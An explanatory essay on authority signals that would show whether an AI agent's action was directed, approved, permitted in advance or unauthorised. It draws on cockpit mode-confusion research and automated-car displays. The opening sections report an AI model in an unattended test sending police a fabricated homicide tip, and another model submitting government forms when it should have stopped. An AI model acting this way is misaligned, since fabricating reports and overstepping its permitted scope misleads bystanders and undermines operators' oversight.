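# How AI agents should signal whether an action is autonomous or human-approved

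## What the question is and the terms it needs

An AI agent is an AI system that doesn't only answer questions but also takes actions through software tools or machines, such as sending messages, changing code, buying things and filling in forms. Sometimes a person has specified the action in advance, or reviewed and approved it. At other times the agent acts under a general instruction, or none. The people affected by the action often cannot tell which happened. An authority signal is any display, label or data field that shows them. Aircraft cockpits, securities exchanges and payment systems already use versions of these signals.

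### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia Police Department a false tip about an unsolved homicide through the public tip form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. "I may have information regarding this case," the model wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). It claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and it asked the police to get in touch. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic itself pointed out that the site gave no description of the perpetrator.

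No employee had asked for a tip. Anthropic was the operator, meaning the organisation that set up and ran the agent. In its automated test, the model made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carried them out. The company had told the model not to create accounts, log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything "destructive". But ABC News quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

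The tip went to spam, for reasons the police have not explained, and never reached the department's Real-Time Crime Center for vetting. Anthropic found the case 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The department did not know about it until then, and afterwards found the tip in the website's records, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

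Anthropic disclosed the tip along with several other incidents, most of which it found in a review of transcripts that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the review started with cybersecurity tests and only later included other runs where the model could reach the internet. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed, so nobody outside the company can work out how often such incidents happen.

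The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said their safeguards had limited the damage, but that this made it no less serious for an AI system to be "presenting fabricated information as though it came from a person" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Anthropic shut down the test process, added a validation step for future tests and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That is probably right for the tip, since no detective received it, but it is hard to know how much of that was luck while the spam flag remains unexplained.

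If the police had asked whether the tip was autonomous or human-approved, the correct answer would have been "autonomous". That would not have helped them much, because the same answer fits an agent that sends appointment reminders under a rule its owner wrote. The police had more reason to ask whether Anthropic had allowed its model to send the tip. That question has no clear answer, because nobody approved the tip, but no instruction ruled out submitting forms.

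### Five states of an action

A finer set of terms distinguishes actions that people specified, accepted, allowed in general or never allowed. The examples below all concern an agent that handles email for a dental practice.

| State | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A person specified the content of the action. | The receptionist types "tell Mr Okafor his appointment is now Tuesday at three", and the agent sends that. |
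| Approved | The agent proposed the action and a person accepted it before the agent carried it out. | The agent spots a double booking and drafts an apology with a new time. The receptionist reads it and clicks "send". |
| Permitted in advance | No person saw the action beforehand, but it falls within a rule or task that a person had set. | The practice manager has set a rule that every patient gets a reminder the day before. Tuesday's reminders go out unread. |
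| Unauthorised | The action falls outside everything a person had allowed. | The agent has leave to write to patients only. It emails a patient's employer to ask when the patient is free. |
| Undetermined | The available evidence does not show which of the other four states applies. | A patient complains about a rude email over an unpaid bill. It came from the practice's account, and nobody can find out who or what sent it. |

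Directed and approved actions differ in where the content comes from. A receptionist who dictates a message for an agent to send has directed the action and knows what the message says. If the agent drafts the message and the receptionist clicks "send", the receptionist has approved the action, but the click doesn't show how much of the draft they read.

"Undetermined" describes the evidence, while the other four terms describe the action. If the practice finds a log next week, the rude email gets a different term. Without "undetermined", people would have to choose among the other four terms. Some would guess, and later readers could not tell the guesses from the findings.

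None of these terms implies that an action was good or bad. For example, a person can direct an agent to send a cruel message, and an unauthorised email may do no harm.

The Philadelphia tip was neither directed nor approved. Taken literally, Anthropic's instructions permitted it in advance, because a person had set the task of doing things on random webpages, filing a tip was one such thing, and forms were not on the forbidden list. But Anthropic's own heading for this kind of case, "submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have", suggests the tip was unauthorised. So does the ban on destructive submissions, if a false lead in a murder inquiry counts as destructive. More evidence might not settle the matter, because what the model did and what the company had told it are not in dispute. The open question is whether the model had permission to do something the instructions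 didn't forbid. Not forbidding an action is not quite the same as permitting it, so "unauthorised" seems the better reading, though not by a wide margin. A signal reading "permitted in advance" is therefore of little use unless it also identifies the rule that gave the permission, so that someone else can check whether the rule covers the action.

Anthropic disclosed an easier case at the same time. A model submitted forms on a government website that the company has not named, "instead of stopping before submission", in Fortune's words. If the task included that stopping point, as the wording suggests, the submission was plainly unauthorised.

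### Who decided, as distinct from who wrote it

Whether an AI system produced something is a separate question from who decided on it. A manager can ask a model to draft a redundancy letter, rewrite half of it and sign it. AI wrote much of the text, but the manager decided to send it. Conversely, an agent can take a notice that a person wrote in full and send it to recipients the agent picked. A label for AI-written text would not apply to that notice, although the agent made the choice that mattered most to the people who received it.

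If the Philadelphia tip had carried an "AI-generated" label, the police would have known that no witness was behind it, but not whether an Anthropic employee had told the model to send it, perhaps as a prank, or an unattended test had produced it. The difference could matter in law. Knowingly giving a false report to the police is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, but CP24's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to police website* (2026) notes that the statute refers to "a person". An employee who dictated the tip might well fit that wording, but it is much harder to see who would if a model made up the tip during an unattended test. Label laws in California and the EU deal with AI authorship, but they also depend partly on who decided, because they exempt some messages that a human has reviewed.

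### Approval prompts and levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment, such as a web browser or a computer's file system. The software through which a model acts on that environment is called a tool. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. One agent can therefore approve another's work without any human involvement, so the words "approved by user" do not establish that a person approved anything.

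An approval prompt is the usual way to get a person's consent to a single action. The developer or the user first decides which kinds of action need consent, such as logging in to a website or spending money. Before taking such an action, the agent pauses and the software shows the user what the agent proposes to do. The agent proceeds if the user accepts; otherwise it offers an alternative or finds another way to continue. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent about to compile a research report asks the user to confirm that it should be a casual document in bullet points. If the user dislikes the idea, they can choose from other formats.

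Feng and colleagues list two open problems with prompts. Users who lose interest start to approve requests without reading them, which the essay calls rubber-stamping. And the agent, or the list it works from, must correctly identify which actions are consequential. The Philadelphia case illustrates the second problem. If Anthropic had required a prompt for everything on its list of bans, the model would have paused before a login or a purchase, but it might not have paused at a police tip form, since forms were not on the list.

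An agent's developers decide how often it stops to ask. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, tools and computer are also the same at every level.

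At the lowest level, the user is an "operator", in a narrower sense than usual. The user does the planning and the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting a search query or completing a line of code. A "collaborator" divides the work with the agent, edits its plan and can take over any part of it. When the user is a "consultant", the agent plans, does the research and asks for the user's opinions. The user can comment, ask for changes or pause the agent, but may be unable to take over. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it is stuck or needs a password or sign-off on something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an "observer", who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

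Since the model and its tools stay the same in this example, the differences in autonomy come from design, not capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent with only a calculator has a good deal of it if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. Anthropic's response to the tip is consistent with this. The company is modifying its training, but it also stopped the test process and cut the internet connection, neither of which makes the model less capable.

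Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when it has to be measured. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks, first alone and then with increasing help from a user, until its success rate passes a threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. But an agent that fails alone because it is bad at the tasks would then rate as less autonomous than a more skilful agent of identical design, so the test also measures capability.

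They also suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, could issue "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. Other developers and agents could look up the certificate, which would help them decide whether to let an agent into a system. It would not replace an authority signal, because a level describes an agent, while the five states describe single actions. The approver-level agent in the essay's example chooses its own datasets and later asks the user to confirm the format of the report. In the same run, it therefore takes one action that was permitted in advance and another that was approved. Someone who receives a message from that agent and knows its level still does not know whether anybody saw the message before it was sent.

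### Four audiences

People need this information at different moments, and they do not all need the same amount of it.

An investigator comes last, perhaps months after the event, and needs the most information. Investigators work from the authority record, which is the stored evidence behind a signal, such as who approved what and when. Anthropic's reviewers were investigators of this kind. They had transcripts of the model's runs and could compare what it did with what the company had told it to do. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after sixty days, the July tip might never have been discovered.

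A bystander is someone whom an agent's action affects but who neither runs nor uses the agent. The Philadelphia police and the victim's family were bystanders. When bystanders receive a message, they need to know whether a person approved it and how to reach the operator, and to be able to find this out without access to the operator's systems. They will usually get less detail than an investigator, sometimes for good reason. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations from the public, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but it directly notified each government agency involved.

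Co-workers are people who share a workplace with the agent but did not give it the task in question. They see its output as a change to shared code or a ticket marked "done". Before they build on that work, they need to know whether a colleague has looked at it and which colleague to ask.

The user needs the information earliest, because they may be the only person who can stop the action. An approval prompt shows what the agent is about to do, but the user also needs to know which mode the agent is in. If they believe the agent will ask before sending an email, but it is set to send without asking, no prompt will appear to alert them to the mistake. Researchers who study cockpit automation use the term "mode confusion" for a mismatch between the mode a person believes a system is in and its actual mode.

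## Cockpit mode displays and the research on mode confusion

Much of the research on mode confusion comes from aviation, because airliners have many modes and pilots spend most of a flight supervising the automation. Pilots still lose track of the current mode, even though they have training, a display that shows it, and good reason to read that display.

### How autoflight modes work

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the autoflight system of the Boeing 737-300, which pilots can use at several levels. For short-term changes, a pilot dials a target into the mode control panel, a strip of knobs and buttons below the windscreen, and presses a button to select a mode. "Heading select" turns the aircraft to the dialled compass heading, "vertical speed" holds a chosen rate of climb or descent, and "level change" takes the aircraft to a new altitude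 while keeping to a target airspeed. For longer stretches, pilots type a whole route into a keyboard unit and engage lateral navigation and vertical navigation (VNAV), and the aircraft follows the route without further input.

Direction, altitude and thrust each have their own modes, so several are active at once. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in Rosenkrans's *Autoflight Audit* (2008). Sherry and Donnelly's *Design of a Display for Alerting Cockpit Automation Function Configuration Changes* (2019) describes the automation as layers of functions that designers have added over the years. These layers interact. For example, VNAV will not start a programmed descent unless the pilots have also dialled a lower altitude into the panel. If they forget, the aircraft flies past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed falls.

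*Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots*, which follows a 1995 paper by Vakil and colleagues, uses the terms "commanded", "automatic conditional" and "uncommanded" for different kinds of mode change. In a commanded change, the pilot presses a button to change the mode. In an automatic conditional change, the pilot arms a mode, which engages once the aircraft meets some condition. An armed approach mode, for instance, engages when the aircraft reaches the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path to the runway. In an uncommanded change, the system changes mode by itself to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a 737-300 pilot selects too steep a climb, for example, the airspeed drops and the system switches from vertical speed mode to level change mode. The rate of climb can then change sharply without further pilot input.

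A button press is a directed action, and an armed capture is permitted in advance because a pilot set the condition. The switch to level change is, strictly speaking, also permitted in advance, but the manufacturer's engineers set that rule, and the pilots may not know it.

The flight mode annunciator, a row of short codes such as "V/S" or "VNAV", shows which modes are active. It is at the top of the screen that shows the aircraft's attitude, speed and altitude. On the generic display in Rosenkrans's article, engaged modes appear in green, with armed modes in white on the line below. Boeing's displays briefly draw a green box around a new mode.

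These codes identify the mode but don't show what caused the change. After an automatic switch to level change, the annunciator looks the same as it would if a pilot had pressed the button. It is therefore not an authority signal, although pilots can often work out who made a change from what they remember pressing.

### What Sarter and Woods found

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe incidents in which the system had surprised them. Of the 135 who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that there were modes and features they didn't understand. The calculations behind VNAV prompted 38 reports, and uncommanded mode changes another 28. Only 15 percent of the pilots replied, and those with an incident to report may have been more likely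 to do so, so the incident descriptions are more useful than the percentages.

Sarter also observed ten crews in 15 simulator sessions while they trained to fly the 737-300. The crews learned the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions, many did not fully understand how the parts of the system worked together.

In the main experiment, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours of experience in highly automated aircraft, and the other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the co-pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer introduced faults and recorded what the pilots did. Sarter and Woods built the flight around the situations that had caused trouble in the survey and the training sessions.

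Few of the pilots had difficulty with routine tasks, such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder:

- **Abandoning a take-off at 40 knots.** Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle drives the engines to take-off power, so the levers move forward again if a pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. When asked for the procedure, 16 of the 20 left out the disconnection.
- **Predicting the display.** Only five pilots could name both of the main codes that the annunciator would show during the take-off run.
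- **Leaving approach mode.** A pilot may have to do this at once to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to do it after the aircraft had locked on to the landing beams, and seven more suggested at least one method that would not have worked.
- **Noticing a lost signal.** When the observer switched off the glideslope signal, its indications vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at it.

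One comment afterwards was "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can fly for years without discovering these gaps in their knowledge, because the aircraft usually works well enough with a few familiar modes.

Sarter and Woods distinguish a mode error from a loss of mode awareness. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the device's current mode. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control. The phone rings during a film and the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is set to control the video recorder, not the television. This error required the viewer to act, and its effect was immediately obvious.

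A person can lose mode awareness without doing anything, by failing to follow what the automation is doing or to foresee what it will do next. They then don't step in when they should. Sarter and Woods cite the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because it was, the selection also activated "open descent", a mode that put the engines at idle. The crew probably weren't expecting a mode change and so didn't look for one. They discovered it ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

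An automation surprise happens when a crew finds that the aircraft is not doing what they expected. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding command, its users do not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Crews generally discovered the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than from the displays.

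### How often pilots miss a displayed change

Rosenkrans quotes a 2004 paper by Daniel Boorman and Randall Mumaw of Boeing on the green box that highlights mode changes: "Boeing research indicates that 30–40 percent of these changes go undetected." Rosenkrans does not describe that research, so it is unclear how Boeing decided that a pilot had missed a change or how many of the missed changes mattered.

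In 1992 an A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. According to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), the crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute, but had probably confused the angle mode with the vertical speed mode, and the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute. *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested the same mix-up in a simulator. Twelve airline pilots flew approaches in the angle mode, and during one of them an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 did not detect the steep descent until the aircraft was well off its path.

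A 2001 study by Mumaw, Sarter and Wickens, cited in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion*, found that pilots usually spent less than 5 percent of their viewing time on the annunciator. This need not be carelessness, since pilots learn to confirm a mode from other signs, such as movements of the throttle levers, according to a paper by Polson and Javaux cited in the same work. That presumably works well when a pilot has pressed a button and expects the change, but less well when the change is unexpected. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* notes that a pilot can also look straight at an indication without understanding it.

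Surveys of pilots give much lower numbers. The 145 airline pilots in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* reported about two mode confusions a year each (2.01 ± 0.40), mostly in the final stages of a flight. Vertical navigation (VNAV) confused them most, and less experienced pilots were more prone to confusion. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots, who reported about three surprises a year. The aircraft ended up in an undesired state in fewer than 10 percent of the cases the paper reviews.

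A pilot who misses a third of all mode changes must miss far more than two a year. Pilots probably report so few because most missed changes are harmless or match what they expected. They can also report only the confusions they eventually noticed, and sometimes they need outside help to notice. In a 2007 incident report that Rosenkrans quotes, wake turbulence knocked a 737 out of heading select during a turn. Neither pilot saw the mode change, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before an air traffic controller corrected it.

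### Nagoya and San Francisco

Rosenkrans describes a crash at Nagoya, Japan, as the accident that people most often cite for raising awareness of mode confusion. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300 from Taipei, was coming in to land with the first officer flying by hand. Japanese investigators later reconstructed what happened:

1. The first officer accidentally triggered the "go lever" on the throttles. This commands a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. Engine power rose, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path.
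2. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage the mode, but it stayed active.
3. The crew switched on the autopilot. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilot began to raise the nose.
4. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the path. On this aircraft, pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in that mode. Instead, the autopilot tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, almost to its nose-up limit. The first officer's push was meanwhile moving the smaller elevators behind it in the nose-down direction, so for a while the two partly cancelled out.
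5. The crew disconnected the autopilot, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling added power, which pushed the nose up further.
6. The captain took over and tried to land, then gave up and let the aircraft climb. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it crashed beside the runway. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

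The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later cited "conflicting actions taken by the flight crew and the airplane's autopilot". A better mode display might not have prevented these conflicts, because the captain knew that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The crew did not know how to leave that mode or what the autopilot would do if a pilot pushed against it, and no alarm warned them that the stabiliser was moving the wrong way. A year earlier, Sarter and Woods had found a similar gap in knowledge among the pilots who could not get out of approach mode.

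The July 2013 crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 that hit the seawall at San Francisco airport, fits the Boeing finding better. During the approach, the pilot flying pulled the throttle levers back to idle, and the automatic throttle switched to "hold", a mode that does not control airspeed. The annunciator showed the change, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise* links the crash partly to the crew's mistaken belief that the automatic throttle would maintain a safe speed.

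### Finding ambiguous modes before a system is built

Asaf Degani, a human-factors researcher, found an ambiguous mode in a car. On a rainy night he set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp and take the bend slowly. Just below 40 the cruise control re-engaged, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection that happened to be empty.

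Andre and Degani use this incident to demonstrate a method that designers can apply on paper. The designer charts every state the machine can be in and every event that moves it between states, including automatic changes, and notes how the controls and displays look in each state. The designer then imagines a user who understands the machine perfectly but doesn't remember what they pressed, and looks for states that this user couldn't tell apart but in which the same event would have different results.

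The car's controls look the same whether the cruise control is on with no speed set or the driver is overriding a set speed with the accelerator. If the driver lifts their foot, the car keeps slowing down in the first case but slows only to the set speed in the second. Even a driver who understands the system perfectly could not tell from that understanding which will happen, so the remedy has to be a better display rather than more training.

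Degani later worked with Michael Heymann on a version for computers. As Bredereke and Lankenau describe it, the analyst writes separate models of the machine and the user's understanding, combines them and searches for combinations that indicate confusion. Degani and Heymann also proposed an algorithm that generates the interface and the user manual.

Bredereke and Lankenau found that nobody had defined mode confusion precisely, so they wrote a definition based on the rule that "the user must not be surprised". The machine should do nothing that the user's mental model rules out and everything that it requires. For example, a caller who has dialled a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone. Not knowing which one they will hear doesn't count as mode confusion, because their mental model allows both, but a phone that gives neither tone breaks the rule.

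The definition has four ingredients. REQ is the machine's behaviour, and REQᴹ is the user's mental model of it. SENSE is what the user's senses pick up, and SENSEᴹ is what the user believes they pick up. Bredereke and Lankenau reduce all of these to whatever matters for safety and combine them in pairs:

P = SENSE(REQ), the behaviour as the user perceives it

E = SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ), the behaviour the user expects to perceive

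A trace is a sequence of events that can occur. A failure is a pair (s, X), which means that after the trace s, the process may refuse all the events in the set X. There is no mode confusion as long as P "refines" E, or in symbols:

E ⊑ P, which means traces(P) ⊆ traces(E) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(E)

The condition on traces means that nothing happens that the user thought impossible. The condition on failures means that the machine never fails to do something the user was entitled to expect. A mode confusion occurs if and only if the relation does not hold (E ⋢ P). If the relation fails only in details that don't affect safety, the result is an automation surprise but not a mode confusion.

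Confusion can arise because the user has wrong knowledge of the machine, leaves out something relevant to safety, misses an event, or makes a slip in following a correct model. The Nagoya crew's confusion came largely from wrong knowledge, while the Asiana crew missed an event. The user may also not be surprised until well after their model has diverged from the machine. In one small example in the paper, the two diverge at the second input, but the user sees nothing odd until the fourth.

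Bredereke and Lankenau tried this on Rolland, a robotic wheelchair in Bremen. The user steers with a joystick, but the software can brake or steer around obstacles. Lankenau, an experienced user, wrote down his mental model of the chair. The researchers then extracted the chair's actual behaviour from its source code and used a program called FDR to compare it with his model.

One confusion was obvious to the researchers before they ran the program. On a curve, the back of the chair swings outwards and may come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The software then intervenes for no reason the user can see, while the user still believes they are in control. The researchers recommend a light that is on whenever the software is avoiding an obstacle or steering back to the original course. Running FDR also showed that Lankenau wrongly believed the wheels always straightened when the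 chair stopped. It showed too that a user's sense of motion can lag behind the joystick, though this hardly matters at 6 km/h.

With the mental model corrected and the senses assumed to keep up, the model checker FDR searched all the remaining possibilities, on the order of 100,000 states, and found no more confusions. This proof covers only one expert's mental model as he described it, and it no longer holds if he forgets something.

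Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) take a broader approach in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*. They adapt System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards in systems whose parts may all work as designed, to mode confusion and illustrate it on the Boeing 777's autopilot. In STPA, analysts map who controls what and what feedback each controller gets, where a controller can be a person, software or a whole organisation. They then ask when a command, or the lack of one, would be dangerous, and what mistaken belief could lead a controller to make that error.

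Unlike the formal checks, STPA covers causes outside the machine and its display, such as an organisation's safety culture, and turns them into design requirements. It does not search every possible sequence as FDR does, so it depends more on the analysts' judgement.

### What the rules require of mode displays

The FAA and its European counterpart harmonised their rules on these systems, and the American version, section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness standards, took effect in May 2006 as the first amendment since 1964. It requires the system to indicate the current mode, armed modes, transitions and automatic reversions. The position of a selector switch does not count as an indication. A switch shows what someone asked for, which may not be what the aircraft is doing. When the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get both a visible and an audible warning. The autopilot also must not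 create a hazard when a pilot pushes against it, as happened at Nagoya.

Rosenkrans reports that the FAA's guidance on the rule, Advisory Circular 25.1329B, calls for an attention-getting cue when an armed mode engages, such as a box that flashes for about ten seconds. The guidance also suggests what some specialists call "bark before bite", a sound when the autopilot is nearing its limits so that the pilot can take over before it disconnects.

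The box probably does not solve the problem. Boeing's displays already had one when its researchers reported that pilots missed 30–40 percent of changes. The disconnection warning is much harder to miss, but it signals only the change from automatic to manual flight. Sarter and Woods found that pilots had the most trouble when moving between automatic modes.

### Observers who are neither trained nor watching

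These experiments tested pilots, so they don't directly measure how well a bystander would understand an authority signal. The Boeing percentage in particular should not be applied to signals from AI agents, because it concerns brief changes on a busy display. A label on an email stays there until the recipient reads it, so they don't need to monitor anything and usually have more than ten seconds.

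Bystanders lack a pilot's training, and even for the Nagoya captain, who had it, being able to name the mode was not enough. A bare term like "permitted in advance" would therefore probably mean little to a patient who gets an email from a dental practice. Plain descriptions may work better. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing has designed an experimental system with only seven modes, whose display describes the flight path in words such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN".

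The aircraft's movement can also alert pilots, even if late. Outsiders can sometimes use behaviour in the same way. The controller who caught the 737's wrong turn didn't need to see its annunciator, but did need to know the assigned heading. A patient who receives an appointment reminder has nothing comparable to check it against, because it reads the same whether or not the receptionist saw it before it went out.

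Those two reminders are ambiguous by Andre and Degani's standard, which is based on what a user can tell apart. But their method and Bredereke and Lankenau's formal definition both concern what a machine might do next. If the practice's agent will behave identically after either reminder, the formal definition does not count them as different modes. An authority signal, however, has to show how a past action came about. Sarter and Woods mention a closer model, a "history" display of the instructions an automated system has received and what it did in response.

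The lost glideslope signal is probably the most useful warning for label designers. Trained pilots took minutes to notice that something had disappeared from a display they were looking at. If an operator labels only the messages a person has approved, recipients of the other messages must notice that the label is missing and know what that means. Drivers of automated cars face a milder version of this problem because, although they have little training, they at least sit in front of the display.

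## How automated cars show who is driving

A single car can offer its driver several kinds of automation. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts these into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway, and the driver can watch a film until the system signals them to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within its operating area.

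Some cars on sale offer both Level 2 and Level 3 automation, as Plum and Shi point out in *Raising Awareness for Confusion* (2025), and newer Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel. A driver with their hands in their lap may be allowed to answer a text message or required to watch the road, depending on the mode. The driver can check the mode on the dashboard, people outside may be able to tell from coloured lamps, and crash investigators can look it up in a log.

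### Traded and shared control

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) distinguishes traded control, where the driver and the automation take turns at a task, from shared control, where they do it at the same time. For example, a motor in the steering wheel might push gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver steers. If the driver also switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front, steering is shared and speed is traded. Automatic emergency braking is also traded control, even though the system takes control without the driver handing it over.

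The three researchers have debated these designs in front of students for ten years. One argues that shared control keeps drivers involved, so they can catch the automation's errors. Another replies that traded control would do more for road safety. They agree that shared control works better in moderately complex surroundings and traded control in simple ones.

"Who is driving?" has a simple answer only under traded control, where the person and the car take turns. When both turn the wheel at once, its angle depends on both, so a signal that names only one of them is partly wrong. The same is true of an email that a person and an AI agent edit together. The signals below all assume traded control.

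### What the driver sees

The main international rule for Level 3 cars is *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The United States is not one of them. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the systems' top speed to 130 km/h and allowed them to change lanes.

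While the system is active, the regulation requires a symbol on the display, such as a steering wheel with the letter "A" or the word "AUTO". It also requires an indication that the driver can notice without looking straight at it, for example a light around the rim of the steering wheel.

Outside this regulation, designers use many different signals. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 103 papers and found that written words were the most common signal, but that designers had no shared vocabulary. Cars had labels such as "assist", "auto" and "manual", while robots had "supervised" or "inspection". Other designs added icons, flashing lights, sounds, a vibrating seat or scents. Most of the experiments took place in simulators or laboratories. The review found only one long-term study of everyday driving,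 which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, tested whether people could read a real dashboard. It showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes-Benz E-Class with a Level 2 system, after giving half of them a short lesson on the icons. Most volunteers could tell when the car was adjusting its speed, but most of those without the lesson struggled to tell when it had stopped steering. The lesson helped many people with that, but even afterwards they often couldn't explain why the steering had stopped. A driver who doesn't know why can't predict when it will happen again.

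Plum and Shi similarly distinguish knowing what each mode does from knowing which one is active. They warn that researchers can't reliably infer either from what a driver does. In their example, the driver of a Level 2 car answers a text from their spouse. This is mode confusion if the driver believes the car is in a mode that allows texting, and misuse if they know it isn't, but the two look identical on video. A driver with a completely wrong idea of the system can also do the right thing by luck. Plum and Shi know of no standard test of mode awareness for cars, and recommend combining several measures.

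### Requests to take over

When a Level 3 system is about to reach its limits, it issues a takeover request, which Regulation 157 calls a "transition demand". It shows a visual warning along with a sound or a vibration. Any built-in screen the driver was using to watch a film or read must switch off at once, as UNECE notes in its introduction to the regulation. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include a vibration, unless the car is standing still.

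The system keeps driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, it starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre", turning on the hazard lights and bringing the car to a stop. Except in a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting this manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

Researchers have studied takeovers far more than most other parts of automated driving. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over and another of 189 studies on the design of the warnings. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers in a simulator hand control to the car and take it back at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and were slower when they had been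 reading. Some of the slower drivers may have seen no reason to rush. But with a range this wide, an average is a poor guide to how long a request should last, and ten seconds will sometimes be too short for a driver who believes there is time to spare.

The regulation has to specify what the system does if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, because a moving car can't wait for an answer. An AI agent asking for approval to send an email, by contrast, can usually wait until the next morning.

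### The turquoise lamps and where they are legal

Nevada was debating an outside signal for automated cars in 2011, when Bruce Breslow, the director of its motor vehicle department, called it the "Bresbulb". Smith traces the idea from there to SAE's recommended practice J3134, which provides for turquoise marker lamps, in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*. Turquoise is useful because ordinary cars don't use it for brake lights, indicators or headlights.

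Mercedes-Benz obtained the first permits for such lamps, in California and Nevada. The California permit was for testing and was initially valid for two years, according to WapCar's *Red for brakes, orange for turns, turquoise for driverless mode*. The Nevada permit covers production cars of model year 2026 and lasts until the state changes its law.

At the federal level, the lamps are still a proposal. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, published a draft rule on 26 October 2026 and took comments until 25 November. According to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*, the draft would let manufacturers fit four to eight cyan lamps, which would shine steadily and all switch on and off together. The lamps would be optional, so a driverless car without them would remain legal.

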